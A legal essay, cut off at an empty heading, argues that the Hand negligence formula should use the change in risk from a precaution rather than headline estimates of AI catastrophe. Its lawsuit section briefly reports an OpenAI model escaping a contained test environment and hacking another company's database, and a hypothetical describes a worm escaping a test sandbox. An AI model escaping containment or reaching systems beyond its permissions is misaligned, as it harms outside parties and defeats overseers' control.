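# Which Probability Belongs in the Hand Formula: The Change in Risk from a Precaution or the Total Risk of AI Catastrophe

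## Negligence, the Hand formula and estimates of AI catastrophe

Negligence is the part of American tort law that lets people recover damages from someone whose carelessness injured them. One test of carelessness is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge carrying flour. Under the formula, a defendant was negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss. AI researchers now publish probability estimates for outcomes such as human extinction caused by AI. Whether any of these estimates can be used as P depends on what P stands for in the formula.

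### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove all four of its elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the plaintiff suffered actual harm.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. Breach is a failure to take that care, and not all risky conduct is a breach. Fathom, a group that works on AI policy, contrasts driving at night, which is risky but not in itself negligent, with driving at night well over the speed limit on a winding residential road. Causation can be hard to show in AI cases because a user and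 several other companies may stand between the developer and the victim.

The Hand formula concerns breach. A developer that skipped a cheap and useful safeguard can fail the formula and still win the case if it owed the plaintiff no duty or if the injury would have happened even with the safeguard.

### The sinking of the Anna C

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour owned by the United States. The Conners Marine Company owned the barge and had chartered it to the Pennsylvania Railroad, along with the services of a "bargee", an attendant who looked after the barge during the working day. Five other barges lay outside the Anna C, so its lines to the pier held all six.

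On the afternoon of January 4 the tug Carroll came to pull a barge out from the next pier. The crew first had to throw off a line that ran between the two groups of barges. A deckhand and a harbormaster, who worked for the company that had chartered the tug, went aboard to make sure the moorings would hold, and readjusted them until they were satisfied. The tug had backed off about seventy-five feet when the Anna C's lines gave way. The six barges drifted downriver together until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. She tipped over, spilled the flour and sank.

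The bargee had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, and he later made up a story to explain his absence. In *Conners Marine Co. v. Pennsylvania R. Co.* (1946), the trial judge in the Eastern District of New York did not think the absence was in itself negligence, since the man had no obligation to anticipate other people's carelessness. Hand disagreed. He reviewed decisions about absent bargees going back to 1843 and found no general rule. He wrote that there could be none, because a barge owner's duty depends on three things that vary with the occasion: "the probability that she will break away", the gravity of the injury if she does, and "the burden of adequate precautions". In algebraic terms, he wrote, "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P".

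Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that a coming storm or a crowded harbor makes a breakaway more dangerous, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that in a harbor as busy as wartime New York, with barges constantly shifting about, it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had some excuse.

The court was judging the carelessness of the barge's owner, Conners, which was suing for damage to its own barge. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) describes how the court divided the loss. Conners recovered in full for the "collision damages", the hole made by the propeller. It had to bear a third of the "sinking damages" itself, because a bargee on board would have called for help and saved the barge.

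The terms of the Hand formula have to be interpreted even in the case that introduced them. Hand defined P as the chance that the barge would break away, but he also found that the bargee could not have prevented the breakaway, since the deckhand and the harbormaster would have ignored any protest from him. The bargee could have changed the chance that the barge would sink once it was adrift and leaking. Feldman and Kim deal with this by multiplying the chance of a breakaway by the sinking damages alone, leaving out the loss that a bargee could not have prevented.

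### B, P and L

B is the burden of the precaution, meaning everything the defendant gives up by taking it. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, counts forgone profits as well as the purchase price. In one of his invented examples, a railroad could electrify its tracks for $35,000 a year but would lose $210,000 in profits from enthusiasts who buy tickets to ride behind coal-powered locomotives, so B is $245,000. For an AI company, B would often include revenue lost by delaying a release, which could easily exceed the cost of the safety work that caused the delay.

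L is the average loss one would have expected beforehand if the harm were to occur. It can differ a good deal from the loss the plaintiff actually suffered.

P is the probability of the harm. For reasons given in the next section, it is better read as the amount by which the precaution would have lowered that probability, though in Hand's wording it looks like the total chance of an accident.

Pandya notes that judges do not typically instruct juries in the Hand formula; juries instead apply the standard of a reasonable person's care. The formula matters mostly to lawyers, who use it to argue that a precaution was or was not worth its cost, and to judges, who can use it when they review a finding of negligence, as Hand was doing. According to Pandya, Hand later cautioned that its quantities are hard to estimate precisely. The formula also does not usually govern defendants such as common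 carriers (railroads and bus lines, for instance), from whom courts demand more than ordinary care, including some precautions that cost more than they save.

### The untaken precaution

A court can apply the Hand formula only to a specific precaution. As Pandya puts it, the plaintiff must usually identify something the defendant could and should have done but did not do. This is called the untaken precaution, and in *Carroll Towing* it was having a bargee aboard on a working afternoon. A court cannot apply the formula to a complaint that a company was reckless about AI in general, because nobody can estimate what the alternative would have cost.

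A plaintiff suing an AI developer could point to many untaken precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages machines around the world. The untaken precaution could be checking before the experiment that the environment was isolated. They also imagine a company that releases a model without evaluating how criminals might use it and without effective safeguards, and someone uses the model to build a worm. The plaintiff could fault that company for omitting a pre-release test, a filter that blocks requests for malicious code, or both. The choice matters because the test and the filter differ in cost and in what they would have achieved.

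Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have named specific precautions that they say it should have taken. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) excerpts a complaint in which a woman alleges that the company's automated system closed her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human reviewer reopened it the next day. She argues that OpenAI should have kept it closed and warned the people whom the chat logs named as targets. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after she tapered off her seizure drug, allegedly on a schedule from ChatGPT. OpenAI's published rules for its models treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit that users cannot override, and the parents contend that advice on prescription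 drugs needed the same hard limit. OpenAI had not answered the parents' complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on it.

### How far negligence law reaches AI developers

Negligence law already covers AI developers, at least in principle. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. Products liability, the law of defective goods, may also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Under a 2025 California statute, a defendant cannot escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

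The general duty of care in negligence protects people against physical injury and property damage, but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent built on an AI model defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim. This limit would not bar claims over deaths in a catastrophe, but van der Merwe and colleagues point to other obstacles when harms are very large. Judges sometimes limit liability because its size is "enormous" or "indeterminate", and plaintiffs cannot collect more than the company has.

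There is little case law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had become dependent on a role-playing chatbot. Fathom reports that the court allowed her negligence claim to proceed. The parties then settled. Commentators disagree about whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left the question open.

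The largest group of suits is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight of them. Five are wrongful death claims. Four rely on negligence per se, mainly citing California's law against aiding suicide. Under that doctrine, violating a protective statute can establish breach, so a plaintiff who succeeds on it may never need to compare B with PL.

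*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, which is closer to deception than to negligence. But they also cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which, as Ramakrishnan recounts it, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Actual lawsuits now involve a failure to isolate a test environment, which had been a law review hypothetical.

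OpenAI has often responded by disputing that it owed a duty, a question that comes before breach. In suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By late November it was asking the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In litigation over a mass shooting in Canada, it told a California federal court that psychotherapists' duty to report a patient's credible threats should not extend to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

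As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided on the merits whether an AI developer breached its duty of care. The closest example is a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, which a California judge let stand in June, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. That case concerned the design of social media platforms, so it is at best an analogy.

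### Headline estimates

The private injury suits concern particular people, and a court can ask what a particular safeguard would have done for them. Much of the public argument about AI risk instead uses total risk, which is the probability that some defined harm occurs from any cause the definition includes. A headline estimate is a published figure for total risk, such as an expert's probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. People in the field often call it p(doom).

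Suppose a researcher puts that probability at 10 percent. (The figure is only an illustration, and published estimates vary widely.) Suppose also that an AI company skipped a $50 million pre-release test, and that its model then caused a disaster which fell well short of extinction. A plaintiff's expert might argue that a 10 percent chance of losing all 8 billion or so people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and that the test would have cost about six cents per expected death. The expert would conclude that B is far below PL and that the company was negligent.

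The 10 percent should not be used as P in the Hand formula, because P must be the change in risk from the test, and the expert's calculation gives the same result whether or not the test would have caught anything.

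## Why the formula takes the change in risk

The plaintiff's expert entered 10 percent as P, which was the probability of the disaster if the company skipped its test. The expert never estimated the probability if the company ran the test. Judging a precaution requires both figures, because its benefit is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it.

### Deriving the rule

Economists who study accidents usually judge a precaution by its effect on social cost, which is the amount people spend on preventing accidents plus the expected cost of the accidents that happen anyway. Let P0 and L0 be the probability of the harm and the average loss without the precaution, and let P1 and L1 be the same quantities with it. If the defendant does nothing, social cost is P0 × L0. If the defendant takes the precaution, social cost is B + P1 × L1. The precaution lowers social cost only if

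B + P1 × L1 < P0 × L0,

which is the same as

B < P0 × L0 − P1 × L1.

Many precautions make an accident less likely without making it any milder. In that case L0 and L1 are the same number, L, and the condition becomes

B < (P0 − P1) × L, or B < ΔP × L.

ΔP is the marginal risk reduction, measured in percentage points. "Marginal" means the reduction from one further precaution, whether that reduction is large or small.

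Hand's version uses the total risk, P, where this one uses the change in risk, ΔP. The two agree only if the precaution removes the whole risk, so that P1 is zero. Otherwise Hand's version overstates the benefit by a factor of 1/r, where r is the relative reduction, the share of the risk that the precaution removes (ΔP divided by P0). Using the total makes a precaution look twice as valuable as it is if it removes half the risk, and a hundred times as valuable if it removes 1 percent.

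A defendant can remove all the risk its conduct creates by not engaging in it. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (Wright 2003) states the formula in these terms, with PL as the risk created by the conduct and B as the burden of avoiding the conduct, including the benefits given up. The arithmetic is sound, but B is then the value of everything the defendant would have to stop doing. An AI developer that shut down would also leave the risk from every other developer in place, so the probability of an AI catastrophe would not fall to zero.

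### Two worked examples

Feldman and Kim imagine an accident with a 10 percent chance of happening and a loss of $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. The potential victim can halve the chance by spending $40 on a precaution. This lowers the expected loss by $50, which is more than the precaution costs, so a victim who skips it is negligent and can recover less, as the owner of the Anna C. did. Feldman and Kim use ΔP for this precaution because it does not reduce the probability to zero. The injurer can prevent the accident entirely for $60, so there they use P and compare $60 with $100.

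Under the formula, the victim should take the $40 step with either probability, since $40 is less than both $50 and $100. If the step cost $70, the result would depend on which probability was used. Someone who used the total risk would call the victim negligent for refusing to spend $70 to reduce the expected loss by $50.

Pandya's coal-powered railroad crosses farmland. Each year its trains have a 50 percent chance of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops on average. The table lists three precautions, each taken on its own.

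| Precaution | Chance of fire | Average loss | Expected loss | Benefit | Yearly cost (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Electrified track | 0% | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Spark arrester | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Water tank | 50% | $175,000 | $87,500 | $12,500 | $15,000 |

The spark arrester cuts the chance of a fire by 20 percentage points, which on a $200,000 loss is worth $40,000 a year. Pandya first prices the arrester at $35,000, which makes the railroad negligent for not installing it. At $50,000, the price in the table, the railroad is not negligent. But someone who used the total risk would compare $50,000 with $100,000 and find the railroad negligent for not spending $50,000 to save $40,000.

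Electrifying the track removes the whole risk, so Hand's simpler form gives the right benefit in this case. The precaution still fails Hand's test because it costs $200,000 and saves $100,000.

The crew can drop the water tank on a fire that has already started. The tank doesn't change the chance of a fire, but it cuts the average loss by $25,000 in the half of all years that have one, which makes it worth $12,500. Applying ΔP × L mechanically would give it a value of zero, because ΔP is zero. The tank is still worth less than its price, although Pandya shows that the answer can change when a plaintiff proposes several precautions together.

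Some precautions change both the probability and the loss. Their benefit can be split into two parts:

ΔP × L0 + P1 × (L0 − L1).

The first part is the value of preventing some accidents, and the second is the value of making the remaining ones less severe.

### What the missing attendant would have changed

The attendant in *Carroll Towing* resembles the water tank more than the spark arrester. The Second Circuit found that he could have prevented the sinking but not the breakaway.

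Let P be the chance that the barge breaks away and collides with something, LC the collision damages and LS the sinking damages. By the derivation above, the expected loss is P × (LC + LS) without an attendant and P × LC with one. The difference is P × LS, the product that Feldman and Kim use. Hand's formula, read literally, would put P × (LC + LS) on the right-hand side, which includes collision damages, such as the hole in the hull, that no attendant could have prevented.

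The court had no figures, but suppose the chance of a breakaway was 1 percent, the collision damages were $10,000 and the sinking damages were $90,000. The attendant's presence would then be worth $900, while the literal formula would give $1,000. The gap is small because most of the loss came from the sinking. If the two damage figures were swapped, the attendant's presence would be worth $100, but the literal formula would still give $1,000.

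One could instead define the harm as the sinking. The attendant then lowers its probability from P to roughly zero, the loss is LS, and the answer is again P × LS. So the change can appear in the probability or in the loss, depending on which event one calls the harm. Switching between the two definitions is a mistake. Someone who defined P as the chance of a breakaway, and then asked only how the attendant would have changed that chance, would get zero and excuse an owner whom Hand found at fault.

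AI safeguards likewise differ in whether they reduce the chance of an accident or the damage it causes. In the example of the escaped computer worm, checking that the test environment was isolated would have made an escape less likely. A plan for warning the owners of vulnerable machines would not have changed that chance, but it might have greatly reduced the damage.

### Economists and the Restatement

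Feldman and Kim trace the standard economic model of negligence to an article that John Prather Brown published in 1973. In this model, the probability of an accident depends on how much the injurer and the victim each spend on care, and the efficient amounts minimize their combined spending plus the expected loss. Because the probability depends on spending, the question about any defendant is how further spending would have changed it.

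In *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983), Grady draws the model as two curves. One shows how much expected harm each additional unit of precaution removes, and the other shows what that unit costs. The total risk is the area under the first curve, and each precaution removes a slice of it. The curve slopes downward because early precautions usually achieve more than later ones, so you cannot work out the size of the next slice from the total area. Defendants should add precautions until the curves cross. Some expected harm remains at that point, but a defendant who has taken those precautions is not negligent if the remaining harm occurs.

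Grady was attacking the conventional theory, arguing that its liability rules would not minimize social cost under uncertainty. He attributed that theory to Brown and to William Landes and Richard Posner, and noted that Landes and Posner had adopted Brown's account of breach in place of Posner's earlier one. According to Birger's *Negligence as Optimization Puzzles* (2015), Landes and Posner were calling the marginal approach the "correct" interpretation of the Hand formula by 1987. Birger lists Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, Steven Shavell and Grady among its other supporters, and says almost every economic scholar of torts has accepted it.

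Under the marginal approach, a court decides whether the defendant could have taken one more precaution that was worth its cost. Birger argues that this goes wrong when precautions interact, or when they achieve little until a defendant has taken enough of them. The main alternative is an "aggregated" approach, in which the court looks for the combination of precautions with the lowest social cost. This approach doesn't use total risk either, because the court would still compare the expected losses under one set of precautions with those under another. The two approaches differ on which alternatives to compare, but both credit a precaution only with the harm it would have removed.

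The Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, is less explicit. The 1934 version, which Wright quotes, weighed the risk of an act against the utility of the act "or of the particular manner in which it is done". The second phrase comes close to the idea of an untaken precaution, since it covers what the defendant gained by not acting in a safer way. Section 3 of the third Restatement lists three main factors: "the foreseeable likelihood that the person's conduct will result in harm", the severity of the harm, and "the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk of harm". The first factor sounds like the total risk from that conduct.

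The words "or reduce" allow for precautions that leave some risk behind, but section 3 does not require subtracting that remaining risk from the original risk. Birger counts the drafters among the supporters of the marginal approach. A lawyer who cites the Restatement for ΔP is therefore relying more on the theory its drafters accepted than on the section's text.

### What judges have compared

*The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) collects decisions in which judges ruled for defendants because the burden of further precautions would have outweighed the reduction in risk. The clearest is *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940). A power line broke in a storm and touched a telephone wire, and the noise traumatized a woman who was on the phone. She argued the power company should have insulated its lines or hung mesh baskets underneath them. The jury found the company negligent, but the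 New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected the verdict. Either precaution would have kept a fallen line live for longer, and the court thought the added danger of electrocution in the street was worse than the danger of a loud noise in the house. Even an accurate estimate of how often power lines fall on telephone wires would not have shown whether the precautions would do more harm than good.

Perry (2024) gives an invented case in which a precaution has a hidden cost to others. A bus driver can slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the risk to pedestrians by $500. The passengers are doctors, and delaying them costs their patients $480. Perry complains that the traditional definition of negligence ignores the $480, so a driver is at fault for omitting a precaution whose true cost is $530. The argument is about B, and Perry counts only the reduction in risk as the benefit.

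Other decisions in Grady's collection support the marginal reading less strongly. In *Adams v. Bullock* (1919), a boy crossing a bridge was burned when the eight-foot wire he was swinging touched the trolley line below. Judge Cardozo overturned a jury verdict for the boy, reasoning that such an accident could have happened anywhere along the route and that insulating a trolley wire was impossible. Grady reads this as a finding that guards would have reduced the risk too little to justify their cost. His reading is fair, but Cardozo wrote about how unlikely the accident was and how hard it was to prevent, and did not separate the risk from the reduction in risk.

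In *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co.* (1997), a garbage truck's noise made a horse bolt and throw its rider. The rider proposed changing the collection hours, closing off the area with warning signs and giving riders a schedule. The California Supreme Court thought these precautions too burdensome and formally held that the company owed no duty. Little of what it said depends on whether P is the total risk or the change in risk. Grady adds that the result would have been different if the driver had seen the horse, because waiting would have been almost no burden.

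*Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co.* (1856) concerned a precaution that would have cost little and would have worked. During the extraordinary cold of 1855, ice covered the plugs of an English water company's hydrants, a pipe burst and a house flooded. Workers could have cleaned off the ice, but they had no experience from which to know that this would help, and the court set aside the verdict against the company. Grady takes the relevant quantity to be the risk that the precaution would have removed, as estimated before the accident. On that view, a plaintiff suing an AI developer has to show that the developer had reason to expect the omitted test to catch that kind of fault. Running the test afterward and showing that it catches the fault is not enough to establish ΔP.

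In *Davis v. Consolidated Rail Corp.* (1986), Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, upheld a jury's verdict for the plaintiff against a railroad because blowing the train's horn could plausibly have reduced the expected harm by more than the burden of blowing it.

The same ambiguity is easier to see in the law of defective products, because courts in design cases often do tell juries to weigh costs and benefits. Owen's *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* reports on a national survey of appellate decisions. Courts generally described the test as weighing a product's risks against its utility, as if jurors had to decide whether the product was good for the world overall. Owen calls this formulation incorrect. He argues that courts meant juries to decide, and juries ordinarily did decide, whether the particular design feature the plaintiff proposed was worth its cost. In *Toward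 a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness*, Owen (1997) calls this comparison "micro-balancing" and considers it the proper one.

Owen's point also shows why courts should not let defendants argue from AI's total benefits. If a plaintiff could use the total risk of AI in the formula, a developer could reply with its total benefits, including every disease it might help cure. The two sides would be arguing about whether AI should exist rather than about the $50 million test at issue in the suit.

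### Wright's objection

All of this assumes that the Hand formula matters to how courts decide negligence cases. Wright argues that it matters very little. Hand was a federal judge from 1909 to 1961, but by Wright's count he mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to resolve whether someone was negligent, even in *Carroll Towing*.

Other judges showed little interest in the formula. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* fifty-seven times between 1947 and July 2002. Twenty-five of those citations came from the Seventh Circuit after Posner joined it, and Posner or his like-minded colleague Frank Easterbrook wrote almost all of them. Wright does not think even these two managed to decide a case with the formula, so he would not accept *Davis* as evidence for it.

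Wright also thinks the formula is wrong as an account of what people owe each other. Most people, he says, believe it is unjust to expose others, merely for your own benefit, to a substantial risk they have not accepted, even if you stand to gain more than they stand to lose. He adds that they admire a rescuer who takes a risk greater than the chance of saving the victim, so long as the attempt is not foolhardy. The Hand formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, regardless of whose they are. Wright thinks courts instead apply standards of justice that depend on the rights of the people involved and the relationships among them.

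Grady replies that judges themselves use cost-benefit analysis to limit what juries can demand. They dismiss claims and throw out verdicts that would require a defendant to take precautions costing more than they are worth. Within that limit, juries can forgive a defendant who omitted a worthwhile precaution, and they often forgive surgeons who leave sponges inside patients. *Carroll Towing* gives a misleading impression of the system because it was an admiralty case, which a judge decides without a jury. Grady thinks an ordinary jury could have forgiven the absent attendant too.

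This reply is consistent with Wright's citation counts, since a judge can refuse to require an expensive precaution without citing Hand. But it is hard to test, because a judge who writes only that a precaution would be too burdensome may have been balancing costs against benefits or may have thought the demand unfair. Grady concedes that modern opinions are less explicit about the balancing than older ones.

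He also limits the claim to precautions suited to this kind of analysis. A surgical team that loses a sponge may have put a sensible amount of effort into counting sponges and slipped anyway, and a court can't easily tell. A company's decision to skip a pre-release test is more like a missing spark arrester, because somebody could have worked out the costs and benefits in advance. An employee who mistakenly reopens a dangerous user's account is closer to the surgical team.

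### If the formula is only a guide

Even if Wright is right that the formula is at most a way of organizing an argument, a plaintiff would usually still have to name something the defendant should have done. To decide whether a reasonable person would have done it, jurors would need to know what good it would have done, because it makes little sense to call someone careless for omitting a step that nobody had reason to think would help. Wright's own account of the 1934 Restatement supports this. He believes its drafters wanted to protect defendants from liability for the inherent risks of valuable activities only if several conditions were met, including that the defendant had reduced those risks as far as feasible without significantly impairing the benefits. To apply that condition, a court would have to ask what further precautions would have achieved.

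The formula's precise threshold does not strictly determine liability. If a precaution costs $50 million and ΔP × L is $60 million, the defendant is negligent under the Hand formula, but a jury might excuse the failure to take the precaution. If ΔP × L is $40 million, the defendant is not negligent under the formula, but on Wright's view a court might still find that imposing the risk was unjust.

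The size of the risk also matters more on Wright's view than under the formula. A company that exposes millions of people to a serious danger for its own profit, without their agreement, may be acting wrongly even if no single precaution would have lowered the danger by much. This is probably the best argument for letting a jury hear about total risk. But the relevant total is the risk that this company imposed on other people, which a probability of extinction from AI in general does not measure.

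## Naming the precaution and the world to compare it with

ΔP is the difference between two probabilities, so anyone who estimates it has to describe both the baseline, in which the defendant does what it actually did, and the same world with the precaution added. Suppose an expert testifies that "better testing" would have cut the risk of a disaster by two percentage points. Nobody can check that figure without knowing which tests the expert has in mind, what testing the company already did, and how the expert assumes other companies and users would have behaved. Two honest experts can disagree widely about the same safeguard because they made different assumptions about these things.

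### One precaution or several

Neither the $50,000 spark arrester nor the $15,000 water tank was worth its price to the coal railroad by itself. But Pandya supposes the two work much better together. With both, the chance of a fire is 30 percent and the average loss is $35,000, so the expected loss falls from $100,000 to $10,500. The pair costs $65,000 and prevents $89,500 of damage, although the separate benefits add up to only $52,500. A railroad with neither device is therefore negligent if the plaintiff names the pair, but not if the plaintiff names either one alone.

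The same figures show how much the value of one device depends on whether the railroad has the other. If the railroad already has an arrester, the tank prevents another $49,500 of damage for $15,000. If it already has a tank, the arrester prevents another $77,000 for $50,000. So a railroad that bought only one device would be negligent for refusing the other, but a railroad that bought neither could defend each refusal separately.

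Pandya connects bundles like this to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every precaution has holes and an accident happens when a hazard gets through all of them. AI safeguards often depend on each other similarly. Software that flags suspicious accounts achieves little if nobody reviews the flags, and reviewers need something to direct them to the right accounts. A plaintiff who names only the software, or only the reviewers, may get a ΔP close to zero.

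Some precautions achieve almost nothing until enough of them are taken. Birger compares them to a dam made of sandbags. A few more bags make no difference when the dam is far below the floodwater or well above it, but near the height of the water they determine whether the town floods. A court that asked only whether one more bag was worth its price would excuse the owner of a dam three feet too low. Isolating an AI test environment can work the same way. If a model could escape through any of ten network connections, closing one may have a ΔP near zero, while closing all ten removes most of the risk, so the plaintiff should name closing all ten as the precaution.

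Thresholds also make past experience misleading. Birger describes Baltimore in the 1990s, where yearly visits to the city's clinics for sexually transmitted diseases fell from 36,000 to 21,000 as the city cut the clinics' budgets. Syphilis rates hardly changed at first, then shot up in 1995. Birger treats the cuts as the only cause for simplicity, but concedes that there were probably several. If the cuts were responsible, an official who measured the effect of the early cuts would have concluded that the clinics did little to prevent syphilis.

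A bundle can also hide a precaution that isn't worth taking. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates*, imagines a cricket club with no fence. A ball leaves the field at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the club looks negligent if the fence is judged as a whole. But the first six feet account for $800 of the cost and $1,100 of the benefit, so the last two feet cost $200 and prevent only $100 of harm. A careful club would have built a six-foot fence, and the ball would still have gone over it.

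Fennell would still hold the club liable. She follows Grady's rule that the plaintiff can name any precaution that would have prevented the accident and was worth its cost as a whole. She argues that if courts always let defendants subtract the part of the fence that wasn't worth building, clubs unsure how high a fence a court will demand would tend to build too low. Building too low saves money on the fence, while a club that builds too high pays for the extra fencing and gains nothing from preventing accidents it would not have been liable for anyway.

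Grady's rule doesn't make a careless club liable for every injury. Someone hit by a ball at sixty feet couldn't recover, because a sixty-foot fence isn't worth its cost. The club also reduces its exposure by building part of the fence. In another of Fennell's examples, the sixth, seventh and eighth feet cost $100 each and prevent $175, $75 and $25 of harm. If the club has a five-foot fence, a pedestrian hit just above six feet can name two more feet as the precaution, which cost $200 and prevent $250 of harm. A pedestrian hit just below eight feet has to name three more feet, which cost $300 and prevent only $275, so that pedestrian loses.

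Grady believes courts already decide cases roughly this way, but a defendant will argue for splitting the fence. Someone who estimates ΔP for a bundle should therefore also estimate how much worse the bundle would be without each part. Pandya's arrester and tank pass that check, but the last two feet of fence do not.

### What the defendant already does

Most safeguards overlap, so a second one usually prevents less than it would have prevented alone. Birger cites a study of heavy smokers, all of whom received counseling. After about a month, 23 percent of those who took a placebo had quit, compared with 36 percent of those who used a nicotine patch, 49 percent of those who took the drug Zyban, and 58 percent of those who used both. The patch therefore raised the quit rate by 13 percentage points when added to counseling alone, but by only 9 points when added to counseling and Zyban. Both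 figures are correct measures of the patch's effect, which depended on what other treatment the smokers received.

An AI company that already trains its model to refuse requests for malicious code and bans suspicious accounts will get less from an additional filter than a company that does neither. A plaintiff who takes ΔP from a study of another company's filter therefore has to check what other safeguards that company had. The defendant's other safeguards belong in the baseline only if they were operating at the time, because a written policy that nobody followed does not reduce the value of a filter.

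Overlap also lets a defendant protect itself with a cheap precaution. Birger shows how, using invented figures and facts adapted from *Hendricks v. Peabody* (1969), a case about a flooded mine.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm left | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Barricades | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Fence | $14,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $24,000 | $18,000 | $32,000 |

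The fence is the best choice, since it prevents $16,000 more harm than it costs. But if the owner has already put up barricades, adding a fence would prevent only another $12,000 of harm and cost $14,000. A court that takes the barricades as given and asks whether the owner should have added something will find no negligence. An owner who expects this can choose the barricades instead of the fence and save $4,000, which exposes other people to an additional $10,000 in expected harm.

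One solution is to let the plaintiff name a substitution. Building the fence instead of the barricades would have cost an extra $4,000 and prevented an extra $10,000 of harm, so the owner was negligent when it chose the barricades. The date of the comparison matters because a year later, the owner has already spent the money on barricades, and replacing them with the fence would cost the full $14,000.

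Birger shows that even this solution can fail. In another version of the example, warning signs do better than either a fence or barricades alone, and neither is worth adding to the signs, but the fence and barricades together would be better than the signs. A court that considers one addition or substitution at a time will never find that pair, and Birger thinks no court could consider every combination in practice. The plaintiff bears the burden of thinking of the right alternative. A plaintiff suing an AI company that bought a cheap filter should consider what the company would have achieved by spending the same money, or a little more, on something else.

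### What the plaintiff has done

The plaintiff's precautions can change ΔP too. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, imagines a factory whose pollution does $90 of damage to the house of a neighbor, Pete. Preventing the damage requires both special paint, which would cost Pete $70, and a filter, which would cost the factory $50. If Pete has not used the paint, the filter would prevent no damage, so the factory is not negligent for not installing it. If he has, the filter would prevent $90 of damage for $50, so the factory must install it or compensate him.

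Pete therefore gains by painting, since he spends $70 to avoid a $90 loss however the factory responds. But he and the factory together spend $120 to prevent $90 of damage. Guttel calls Pete's paint an "opportunistic precaution". It makes the factory's precaution look worthwhile, which is almost the reverse of Birger's example, where the mine owner's barricades make its own next precaution look worthless.

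Guttel gives another version in which only the probability changes. The pollution has a 60 percent chance of doing $200 of damage, and the filter alone reduces the chance to 50 percent. If Pete has spent $25 on paint, the filter reduces it to 30 percent. So ΔP for the same $50 filter is 10 or 30 percentage points, and the filter is worth $20 or $60.

Courts do not usually ask how the plaintiff's precautions affected the value of the defendant's precautions. In *Peacock's, Inc. v. Shreveport Alarm Co.* (1987), burglars got into a shopping center's utility room and disabled a jewelry store's alarm through a telephone wire. The court compared the cost of keeping the utility room locked with the expected loss, and decided for the store. Guttel points out that the lock could have prevented the burglary only because the store had paid for an expensive alarm, a cost the court left out. There is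 no evidence that the store bought the alarm to shift costs onto its landlord, and it may well have been worth buying.

Guttel would excuse the factory if Pete painted his house as a tactic. If Pete had an innocent reason, Guttel would require the filter, because once the house is painted the filter is worth its cost. This seems sensible in principle, but it makes the answer depend on Pete's motives, and Guttel admits that nobody has yet studied how well judges could identify them. In AI cases, innocent differences between customers will probably be a more common problem than tactics. A developer's warnings about suspicious activity have a larger ΔP if a business customer has staff who can act on them than if it has nobody to read them, so an estimate should specify which customer it describes.

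### What other people do

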